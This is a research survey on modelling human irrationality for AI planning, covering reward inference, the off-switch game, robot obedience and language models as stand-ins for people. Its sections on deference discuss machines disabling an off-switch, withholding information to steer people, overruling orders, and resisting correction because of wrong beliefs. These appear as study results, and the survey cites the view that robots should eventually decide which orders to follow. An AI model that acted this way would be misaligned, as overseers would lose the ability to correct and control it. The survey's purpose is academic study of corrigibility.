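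The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the model of the person. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a clone on their play. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they reached the landing pad. A planner that modelled them as near-optimal pilots wrongly inferred where they were trying to land. The planner's estimate steadily improved as the researchers mixed more of the clone into its model.

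Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, that log-concavity is hard to check, and that two rewards can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. These are fair criticisms of the theorem, but their results concern the worst case over a very wide range of rewards, and they acknowledge that a narrower range might avoid some of these problems. In the landing game, the only unknown was the horizontal position of the pad. No position corresponds to adding 910 on one step and subtracting 1,000 on the next, so the planner could not infer a reward like that.

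How much a modelling error matters therefore depends heavily on what the designer already knows about the form of the reward. A rough model of the driver can be enough for a planner choosing among a few plausible destinations, but not for one that considers every conceivable reward. However, narrowing the range risks excluding the true reward. The planner must also know which options the person had. If the shop had sold out of decaf, the shopper's jar of ordinary coffee would be very little evidence of her taste. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic.

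### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan and colleagues found that people's irrationality can help a planner learn what they want, if the planner models it correctly.

A fully rational person always picks the better of two options, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 3, so a planner can learn the order of her preferences from her choices but not their strength. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 picks the better option 55% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and 99.8% of the time when it is 3, so a planner that knows β can work out the difference from how often she errs. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a planner can learn nothing about the reward from fully rational behaviour but can identify it completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

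Short-sightedness can help in the same way. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the planner wants to know how much she cares about speed. A driver who looks far enough ahead merges between the same two cars whatever her preference. A short-sighted driver does so only if she doesn't care much about speed, and otherwise leaves the road to overtake. There were four possible rewards, so the planner started with a probability of 25% for the true one:

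| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The planner learned almost nothing from the driver who looked seven steps ahead. In the random MDPs, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some strength, led to better inference than full rationality did, given enough data. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

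All these people were simulated, and the planner knew exactly how each of them chose. Real people's behaviour may contain the same information, but a planner can extract it only with a good model of how they choose. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The idea is intriguing, but the example of the driver who left the road suggests that it would be dangerous in traffic.

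### Inferring planning depth along with the reward

In work published in November 2026, Kim and colleagues fitted a mixture of planners with different planning depths to the behaviour of people crossing a road and overtaking on a highway. They also used it to infer what those people wanted. The planners share one reward but differ in how many steps of it they add up explicitly, and each uses a learned estimate for the later steps. A separate network sets each planner's weight in each state.

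This rests on a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, that a person wants the same thing throughout and only her foresight varies. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes it had not trained on:

| Method | Crossing (52 people) | Overtaking (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, full horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
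| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behavioural cloning, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

A single limited depth accounts for more than half of the improvement over the standard method in the crossing game, while mixing depths accounts for most of it in the overtaking game. Behavioural cloning still predicts best in both games, so someone who only wants to know what people will do next doesn't need to infer a reward.

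The method partly separated what people wanted from what they did. Kim and colleagues sorted situations in the crossing game into ten kinds, based on where the person was and how close the cars were. The inferred reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, although people stood still more often than they stepped forward in six of them. The method attributed the waiting to the traffic, whereas a reward that copied people's actions would have implied that they liked standing in the road.

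It is much less clear that modelling depth produced a better reward. The new rewards correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game. Two runs of the new method that differed only in their random starting points correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the model of foresight altered the reward little more than running the same program again. This is partly because every depth has equal weight during training, and the network that varies the weights from state to state learns only after the reward is final. The network therefore improves predictions of what people do without changing what the method infers they want.

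## Should a machine defer to a person who may be wrong?

A machine that infers a person's goal from her imperfect behaviour may infer the wrong one. As a safeguard, it can tell her what it is about to do and let her stop it. This protects her only if she tends to stop bad actions and allow good ones, so the safeguard also depends on her rationality.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value it might have. As in an assistance game, the robot's aim is to do what is best for her. It has three options:

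- Act at once without consulting her, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. She can allow it, which is worth U, or switch the robot off, which is worth 0.

Write E[ ] for an expected value, and π(U) for the probability that she allows an action worth U. Acting is worth E[U] on average, and waiting is worth E[π(U) × U]. A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so π(U) × U equals max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average is at least as high as either alternative:

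E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to her is therefore never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof uses the premise of rationality at one step, where it replaces π(U) × U with max(U, 0). If the person chooses in any other way, the inequality can fail.

Suppose a home robot could throw out a pile of old papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 if they are junk, which has probability 0.6, and −10 if their owner needs them. The expected value of acting is therefore 6 − 4 = 2, while switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a person who always judges correctly has an expected value of 6, because she allows the action when the papers are junk and stops it otherwise.

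The robot must also treat her choice as evidence about U. She allows the action 60% of the time. If a planner replaced her with a coin that comes up "allow" at that rate, waiting would seem worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a coin to lightning, which might switch a robot off but is no evidence of whether its plan was good.

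The inequality is closely related to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a machine might still not defer, because it might not value learning or might not be certain that it would learn her actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the robot can find out what she wants in some other way, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

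### When the judge makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e. She correctly lets the robot throw out junk with probability 1 − e, and wrongly lets it throw out papers she needs with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than the 2 from acting as long as the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. When the two possible values are equal and opposite, as here, the robot should defer to anyone who is wrong less often than its own best guess.

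A more confident robot should therefore defer only to a more reliable person. If it is 95% sure that the papers are junk, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, where e is the person's error rate, so it should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the person is rational. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

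The person may also be more prone to one kind of error than the other. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for separate error rates for good and bad actions. Deferring is worth 2, the same as acting, if the owner approves everything, and 0 if she refuses everything. If she always approves throwing out the junk but also approves throwing out the papers she needs 30% of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 1.2 = 4.8.

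Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational person. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with its value. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is unsure enough about U and her decisions depend strongly enough on it.

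In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, rather than when it was as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose a good action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a machine whose uncertainty comes from learning. In each of 1,000 simulations, the machine learned from 30 comparisons a person made between risottos with different amounts of butter, some of them mistaken, and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. The machine sometimes deferred when its learning method kept track of uncertainty, but never when the method kept only the most likely set of preferences, as an ordinary neural network does.

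Benavoli and colleagues also show that if communicating lowers the payoff, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. For an unsure machine, the highest acceptable error rate falls. If asking the owner about her papers takes time worth 1 point, deferring is worth 5 − 10e, and the limit drops from 0.4 to 0.3.

### Should a robot follow orders?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the person orders an action at each step instead of approving proposals, and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot treats her orders as evidence of what she wants and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

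A robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders, and acts on what it learns, never does worse on average than one that always obeys, if its models of her behaviour and her possible preferences are correct. Always obeying is optimal only if she is rational. As the robot learns her preferences, it comes to follow only the orders that serve them. The more often she errs, the more it eventually gains from this, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders reveal less about her preferences.

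This is a strong argument against blind obedience, but it depends on the models being correct. Suppose a robot starts out 90% sure that its owner prefers coffee to tea, with the preferred drink worth 1 and the other 0. She orders tea. If the robot correctly models her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 3, the order multiplies the odds in favour of tea by exp(3), or about 20. The robot is then 69% sure that she prefers tea, so it obeys. If it wrongly assumes β = 1, it is only 23% sure and makes coffee, and she has to order tea three times before it obeys.

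Milli and colleagues prove that a simpler robot avoids this problem. It ignores its initial beliefs and uses maximum likelihood, adopting the preferences that make her orders most likely. A wrong β then changes only the scale of its estimate and not its choices. This robot also follows her first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences would. However, the proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, which a short-sighted person is not.

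A wrong model of the reward does more damage. Suppose a car's model includes only time and fuel, and its owner orders it to take a slower, longer road because she likes the view. No wish to save time or fuel could explain the order, so the car treats it as a mistake. In simulations with 10 possible actions, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed too much, but still did better than the one that always obeyed.

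Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always have done so. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. They recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but err on the side of obedience for now.

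### Overrating people and underrating them

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, recognise a danger on both sides. A machine that always does as it is told may be unsafe, but a machine that refuses is sometimes wrong. The robot with the old papers shows how much each error can matter. This table compares what it earns when it misjudges its owner's error rate with what it could have earned:

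| Robot's confidence that the papers are junk | Owner's true error rate | Robot's estimate of it | Robot's choice | Earns | Could have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.45 | Acts | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.10 | Defers | 1.5 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.30 | Acts | 9 | 9.4 |
| 95% | 0.30 | 0.01 | Defers | 6.5 | 9 |

In these cases, the unsure robot loses more by underrating the owner's judgement than by overrating it, and the reverse is true of the confident robot. This would suggest that confident machines should overrule people more readily, but only if their confidence is justified. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the papers are junk when the true probability is 60%. If the owner errs 10% of the time, the robot expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from deferring, so it acts. At the true probability, acting earns 2 on average and deferring would have earned 5.

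The robot cannot discover its error by repeating the calculation, because the calculation starts from the false 95%. This is a good reason to err towards deference while a machine's models are untested. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar result by Ryan Carey. A machine that starts with the wrong beliefs about a person's rationality or values can go on resisting correction, even though its designers used a framework meant to make it defer.

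Another approach is to reward deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of reward functions guarantees that a machine stays open to correction in one version of the off-switch game. Deference then depends less on the machine's estimate of how rational the person is, but the person's mistakes still do harm.

### When the person and the machine know different things

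The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, someone wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, but the machine doesn't. The machine knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

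| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she refuses with version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees with version 2.0, where it is 2. The overall average is 1. Running legacy code without asking, and asking only about modern code, raises the average to 7/4. The best plan therefore doesn't consult her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and has the same goal as the machine.

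Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if the person has all the machine's information, and never needs to defer if it has all of hers. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the machine always asked her before running code when she could see only the first digit of the version number. When she could see the whole number, the best plan was to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. How often a machine defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves someone. These results cover a single decision, with free communication and a machine that has the right goal.

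The best plan also requires her to realise that a request means the code is modern. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows what can happen when people don't draw such conclusions. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp that is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. The robot can detect a bad shelf, but its supervisor knows only that 30% of shelves are bad. She would therefore value the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and allow it.

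Suppose the robot finds a bad shelf, and asking her incurs a loss of 100. If she would treat the request as routine and allow the grasp, asking only adds to the loss, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the shelf collapses. If they both understand that the robot asks only about bad shelves, she stops it, and they lose 100 instead of 840. She calculates correctly in both cases, but in the first she would ignore the evidence in the request. Tong shows that she can learn over repeated rounds, either from accidents or from the requests themselves. Requests work as warnings only if they are selective, because she learns nothing about a particular grasp if the robot asks before every one. An earlier model, *The Oversight Game* (2025), addresses the related problem of when to use limited human oversight.

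A machine that defers to a person may still affect her decision by choosing what information to show her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a person choosing between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, leaving her with its expected value of 4. A rational person would average 4 with either. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she often chooses the worse setting when she learns from the manual that the better one is worth only 1.

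A helpful machine could therefore have a reason to withhold information. The gain here is small and depends on her errors following the Boltzmann formula. Emmons and colleagues also find reasons to withhold information that do not depend on irrationality. For example, a machine that cannot speak might hide incompatible software from a list to steer her towards a version that works. They prove that this reason disappears if the machine can freely tell her what it knows.

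More information can also mislead someone who doesn't realise that she has already seen part of it. Suppose a doctor thinks a disease is as likely as not until a scan raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A machine that has read the same scan also reports odds of 4 to 1. If she treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that when a person and a machine share some but not all of their evidence, this double-counting can make a weak machine's advice worse than none. A capable enough machine adds enough new information to outweigh the error.

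## Which models of people improve planning, and what do they cost?

A machine that advises a person, works beside her or decides when to defer to her needs some model of how she behaves. Designers who drop the assumption that people are fully rational can instead use networks that imitate people, formulas from behavioural economics, simulated people with limited memory or patience, or general-purpose language models. The most important test of these models for planning is whether a planner built on one does better with real people. The chess network trained on Lichess games passed this test with weaker players, and the cooks cloned from human play in *Overcooked* passed it by a narrower margin. Many other models have passed only easier tests, such as predicting recorded choices or helping simulated people.

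### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people on one task, a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The player builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks and sees the plan as a transparent blueprint. The assistant can't see the blueprint, so it has to infer the plan from what the player builds. They both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block.

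Two of the models assume that people build as well as they can. One uses AlphaZero and plays close to optimally. The other uses reinforcement learning with a bonus for varying its actions, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three more models are clones of real players, trained on recorded sessions by five people. The players had an experienced human helper in half of the 18 sessions. One clone learned from the sessions with a helper, one from those without, and one from all 18.

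The last three models add search to the clones with a method called piKL. piKL starts from the clone's probability for each action, looks ahead along the more likely ones, and favours those that lead to more correct blocks. The resulting model keeps human building habits but still works towards the finished house.

The table compares four of the models with people building alone. For the clones, with and without search, it shows the versions trained on all 18 sessions:

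| Model | Typical probability given to a person's actual action | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to optimal | 0.1% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 0.0005% | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Clone | 15% | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 14% | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The two rational models built far too fast and hardly ever predicted what people did next. One likely reason for the poor predictions is that a house can be built in many equally good orders, and the reward doesn't favour the one a person would use. The clone predicted single actions best but built too slowly. Its small errors add up because a misplaced block puts it in a situation that no recording covers, which makes its next guess worse. Adding search brings the clone back towards the goal with very little loss of accuracy. The combined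 model closely matches people's speed, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues chose how strongly the search should follow the clone with that speed in mind.

They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight, using 100 houses per pairing. Assistants trained with the search-based clones did best overall, judged by how much of the house the pair finished and how few actions the simulated person needed. Assistants trained with the two rational models did worst. However, six of the eight test partners came from the same 18 recordings, so the comparison favored assistants trained with models from those recordings.

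Sixteen real players then tried the assistant trained with the best search-based clone. Each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and in the other four they worked, in varying order, alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Players needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed that the new assistant removed other wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

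This assistant therefore helps real people. It is less clear how much its human model contributes, because the players never played with the assistants trained with rational models, and the imitating assistant was trained by an entirely different method.

How much a model of people helps also depends on the planning method. With the same clone playing the person, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the best resulting assistant built 7% of the house. An assistant trained with their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, built 27% and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the plan of the house and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search for the assistant's best action. The standard algorithm has to learn to predict and to act at the same time from a very noisy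 reward, and it mostly learned to do nothing.

### A robot that expects caution

The Boltzmann formula always makes the best action the most likely one, so it cannot describe cases where most people choose the worse of two options. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with cumulative prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

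In an initial survey, 30 people imagined reaching a yellow traffic light while returning a rental car. They could stop and be fined for lateness, or accelerate and get a $500 ticket if the light turned red. Stopping was the better choice when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, and accelerating was better when the chance was 5%. Most people stopped in both cases. The two models predicted equally well when stopping was optimal, but the prospect-theory model was significantly better when accelerating was. In other questions, where one option was much better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time. The prospect-theory model's extra detail therefore seems to matter mainly when the options are close in value.

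A second task tested whether a robot that predicts people better also works better with them. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into one of two towers. The stable tower was worth 20 points. The unstable one was worth 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Ten people practised in the lab and then built a tower with each of two robots, one using a Boltzmann model of people and the other using prospect theory. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann robot predicted that they would choose the unstable one, and it often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, the pair finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. People also felt more efficient with that robot, although their preference for working with it was just short of statistical significance.

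This is an early, direct success on the test with real people, but a small one. The task was a single choice between options only one point apart. A robot that had counted which tower people built during practice might have done as well. A behavioural model is more valuable when the odds or rewards change, because a count from the old situation no longer applies.

The source of the parameters also matters. With prospect theory's standard values, the stable tower is worth 20^0.88, or about 14.0, and the unstable one 0.26 × 105^0.88, or about 15.7, so the theory wrongly predicts that people will choose the unstable tower. Lowering the exponent from 0.88 to 0.6 gives 6.0 and 4.3, which predicts the right choice. Kwon and colleagues' model succeeded because they fitted the parameters to people's choices. Adjusting the parameters could also make it fit the opposite behaviour, and they warn that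 a robot with too little data could overfit.

### Planning when people follow prospect theory

Prospect theory makes planning over a sequence of choices much harder, because the Bellman equation no longer applies. Brihaye and colleagues give an algorithm for problems in which the reward depends on which final state the process reaches. Each policy gives a probability of reaching each final state. The algorithm searches all the combinations of probabilities that policies can achieve for the one with the highest value under prospect theory, then finds a policy that produces it.

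Maximising expected utility over this set is easy. The value is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the best combination lies at a corner, and corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Under prospect theory the value can have several peaks, some of them inside the set, and an algorithm that climbs the nearest one may miss the highest. A search guaranteed to find the highest peak can take time exponential in the size of the problem. Brihaye and colleagues approximate the value, to any precision the user chooses, because the formulas involve roots and the exact value may be irrational.

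In problems of this kind, the best policy depends only on the present state, although it may have to randomise. An algorithm can quickly compute the value of a fixed policy, so working out how a person would judge a given plan is much easier than finding the plan she would like best.

Some earlier methods avoid the difficulty by applying prospect theory separately at each step, but this makes a different assumption about how people judge a plan. Suppose a prize requires two successes in a row, each with a probability of 10%. Someone who considers the whole plan sees a 1% chance and gives it a weight of about 5.5%. Someone who considers each step separately gives each success a weight of about 19%, for a combined weight of about 3.5%. A designer would need evidence about which of these people do, because a method that is easier to compute may not describe them accurately.

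A designer must also decide whether to use prospect theory to predict people's choices or to set the planner's goal. The cup-stacking robot used it to predict a person, then planned for the best actual result. Brihaye and colleagues' algorithm maximises the prospect-theory value itself, so it plans using the person's own weighing of risks. For the safe and risky bets described earlier, it recommends the safe one. An adviser who considered the person's distorted sense of the odds a mistake would explain the actual odds and might recommend the risky bet. The algorithm comes with proofs, but trials would be needed to learn which advice people are glad to have taken.

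Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, study games in which people and machines are opponents. They explain that such a game may have no Nash equilibrium, the usual solution, when some players have prospect-theory preferences, so researchers have had to define other kinds of equilibrium. They simulate games between these players and ordinary reward maximisers, and describe the result as a framework for comparison, not a prediction of how people will behave.

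### Assistants that allow for memory and effort

A planner can also model the limitation that causes a person's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues simulated forgetful people in a T-shaped maze and built an assistant that estimates how forgetful each person is. For each rate in a list of possible forgetting rates, the assistant simulates several versions of what the person may now remember and works out what she would do in each case. It then gives more weight to the rates that best predict her actual moves. If she is eight times as likely to turn back and check the object at a rate of 0.7 as at 0.1, seeing her do so multiplies the odds of 0.7 against 0.1 by eight. After 45 steps, the average error in the estimate was 90% lower than after the first step. Rates of 0.4 and 0.6 took longer to tell apart because they lead to similar behaviour.

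The assistant can remind the person what she saw, for a small penalty, or tell her where to go, for a larger one. It learned to leave people alone when their forgetting rate was 0.3 or below. At middle rates it gave many more reminders, often just before the decisive turn. At 0.9 and above it relied more on direct instructions, since a reminder is useless to someone who will forget it at once.

The same team studied a different limit in Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*. An assistant suggests changes to something a person is working on, such as a program or a design, and she accepts or rejects each one. Large changes are harder for her to check, so she may reject a good one. If a proposal would improve the work by ΔV and lies at distance d from its present state, she accepts with probability

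1 / ( 1 + exp( −κ × (ΔV − ρd²) ) )

Here ρ is how hard she finds it to evaluate distant proposals, and κ is how consistently she responds to the balance of gain and effort. Suppose an assistant can propose either a small patch to a program (ΔV = 2, d = 1) or a complete rewrite (ΔV = 5, d = 4). With κ = 1, someone with ρ = 0.1 accepts the rewrite 97% of the time. Someone with ρ = 0.5 accepts it 5% of the time but accepts the patch 82% of the time. An assistant that considers only the quality of its proposals would keep offering both people the rewrite.

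To learn a person's ρ, the assistant may have to make proposals that she will probably reject. It learns almost nothing about ρ by proposing a tiny change, which almost anyone can check, or an enormous one, which almost anyone would refuse. The study proves that, if effort eventually grows faster than the gain, the proposal that reveals most about ρ always has less than a 50% chance of being accepted.

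In simulations with large changes that were hard to check, a planner that estimated each user's ρ and κ and looked two proposals ahead led 51.5% of users to the goal they preferred. A planner that estimated the same traits but looked only one proposal ahead led 21.5% there, and one that used average values of ρ and κ for everyone led 20%. Estimating individual traits therefore added almost nothing unless the planner also looked two proposals ahead. A planner that was given each user's traits from the start succeeded 99% of the time. When proposals were easy to check, the two-step planner had no advantage over the simpler ones.

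These studies did not test either assistant with real people. The simulated users behaved according to the model that the assistant assumed, so the results show only how much a correct model would help.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about human behaviour, so a designer might use one to predict what a person will do. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a language model to simulate the human when training future assistants, perhaps after training it further on real conversations.

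In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how well five language models could predict people's recorded choices in 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices.

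Reasoning step by step made the models more rational but not much better at predicting people. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with the payoff rule rose from 0.41 to 0.93, while its correlation with people's choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64 and its average squared error got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and those predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

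The payoff rule is a narrow standard of rationality, since a fully rational person can be cautious about money. The predictions about people were still wrong, whether or not we call their choices rational.

In a second experiment, the models inferred someone's preferences from her choices, and GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers. Liu and colleagues point out that people also tend to assume that others act rationally, so the models had learned how people explain one another's behaviour, which differs from how people behave. This makes it easy to overrate a language model as a model of human behaviour, because its explanation of a stranger's actions will sound right to us.

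The same tendency appears in games. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models from 2024 and 2025 play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average wins. Suppose the fraction is two-thirds. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best answer is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best answer is 22, and continuing this reasoning leads to 0. People rarely go that far. In a 1995 experiment, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10.

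The researchers recreated 16 earlier experiments and described the human opponents to each model. The models adjusted, choosing numbers near 0 against game theorists and higher ones against first-year students, but their play was still more sophisticated than the original participants'. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes them as playing "too smart" and losing. If the average is 30, the target is two-thirds of that, or 20, and a player who answers 5 loses to one who answers 22.

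With only two players, the lower number always wins because it is closer to two-thirds of the average. Choosing 0 therefore can't lose, but none of the language models identified this. Alekseenko and colleagues add that language models don't always overestimate opponents, since such models reasoned less deeply than people in a different game.

Language models also mispredict people in other games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects 15 studies that compared language models with people, most of them using older models. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In another, models split money more fairly than people did. In a third, stronger reasoning moved the results closer to the theoretical solution and further from people's choices. A planner that used such a model would expect people to be too generous in one situation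 and too logical in another, so no single correction would fix both errors.

Teo argues that the gap is structural, because a language model can reproduce textbook solutions without the mental limits that lead people away from them. The evidence for this is mixed, since Teo also cites work in which training on results from social-science experiments brought a model's answers 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. This suggests that language models, like other networks, can learn to predict people from records of what people do. These findings come mostly from models released before 2026. The much stronger models now in use may be better at separating what a person should do from what she will do, but stronger reasoning alone did not make the older models better at this.

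### Data, computation and misplaced detail

The most accurate models need records of people's behaviour. The chess network learned from 256 million positions, but the Minecraft clones learned from only 18 sessions. With so few sessions, a network can memorise its examples instead of learning general habits. To reduce this risk, Laidlaw and colleagues took two standard precautions: they altered the recordings to create extra examples and randomly switched off parts of the network during training. Without the random switching, the typical probability that their best clone gave to people's actions fell from 15% to 8%, and the share of the house it finished in 20 minutes fell from 71% to 49%. Even with both precautions, the five recorded players may not represent everyone who will use the assistant.

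Records of people's behavior can also become out of date once people start interacting with a machine. The Minecraft clone trained on people building alone was slightly worse at predicting people who had a helper than the clone trained on sessions with a helper. In the laboratory study *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, the same people played the number-guessing game for cash prizes against each other and against language models. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents*, people chose significantly lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose 0. A planner trained on games between people would therefore mispredict the same people when they know they are playing against a machine.

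Computation limits how much detail a planner can use. Before each suggestion, the proposal planner evaluates every pair of proposals, every pair of responses and every combination of traits. With 100 possible proposals, two possible responses to each and 1,000 combinations of traits, that is 100² × 2² × 1,000, or 40 million cases. Looking one proposal further ahead would multiply this by 200. The memory assistant needs a solved policy for each of 11 forgetting rates, and a second trait with 11 levels would raise the number of policies to 121.

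More detail can also make predictions worse. Suppose a designer has no data on the two towers and borrows textbook parameters. The simple Boltzmann model, with β = 1, gives the unstable tower a 73% chance of being built, since it is worth 21 and the other is worth 20. Prospect theory gives it an 85% chance. People in the laboratory built it 25% of the time. Both models overestimate, but the more realistic one is further off, and a robot that relied on it would be more confident in the wrong prediction and get in people's way.

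A detailed model can fail less visibly when it describes the wrong limitation. The memory assistant assumes that people make mistakes because they forget, and it estimates only how much they forget. Suppose a woman in the maze remembers the object perfectly but goes back to check it before choosing an exit. The assistant can only explain this by a high forgetting rate. Each check strengthens its inference that her memory is poor, and it starts reminding her of things she already knows. A cruder assistant that only counted how often she reached the right exit would not have given her these reminders.
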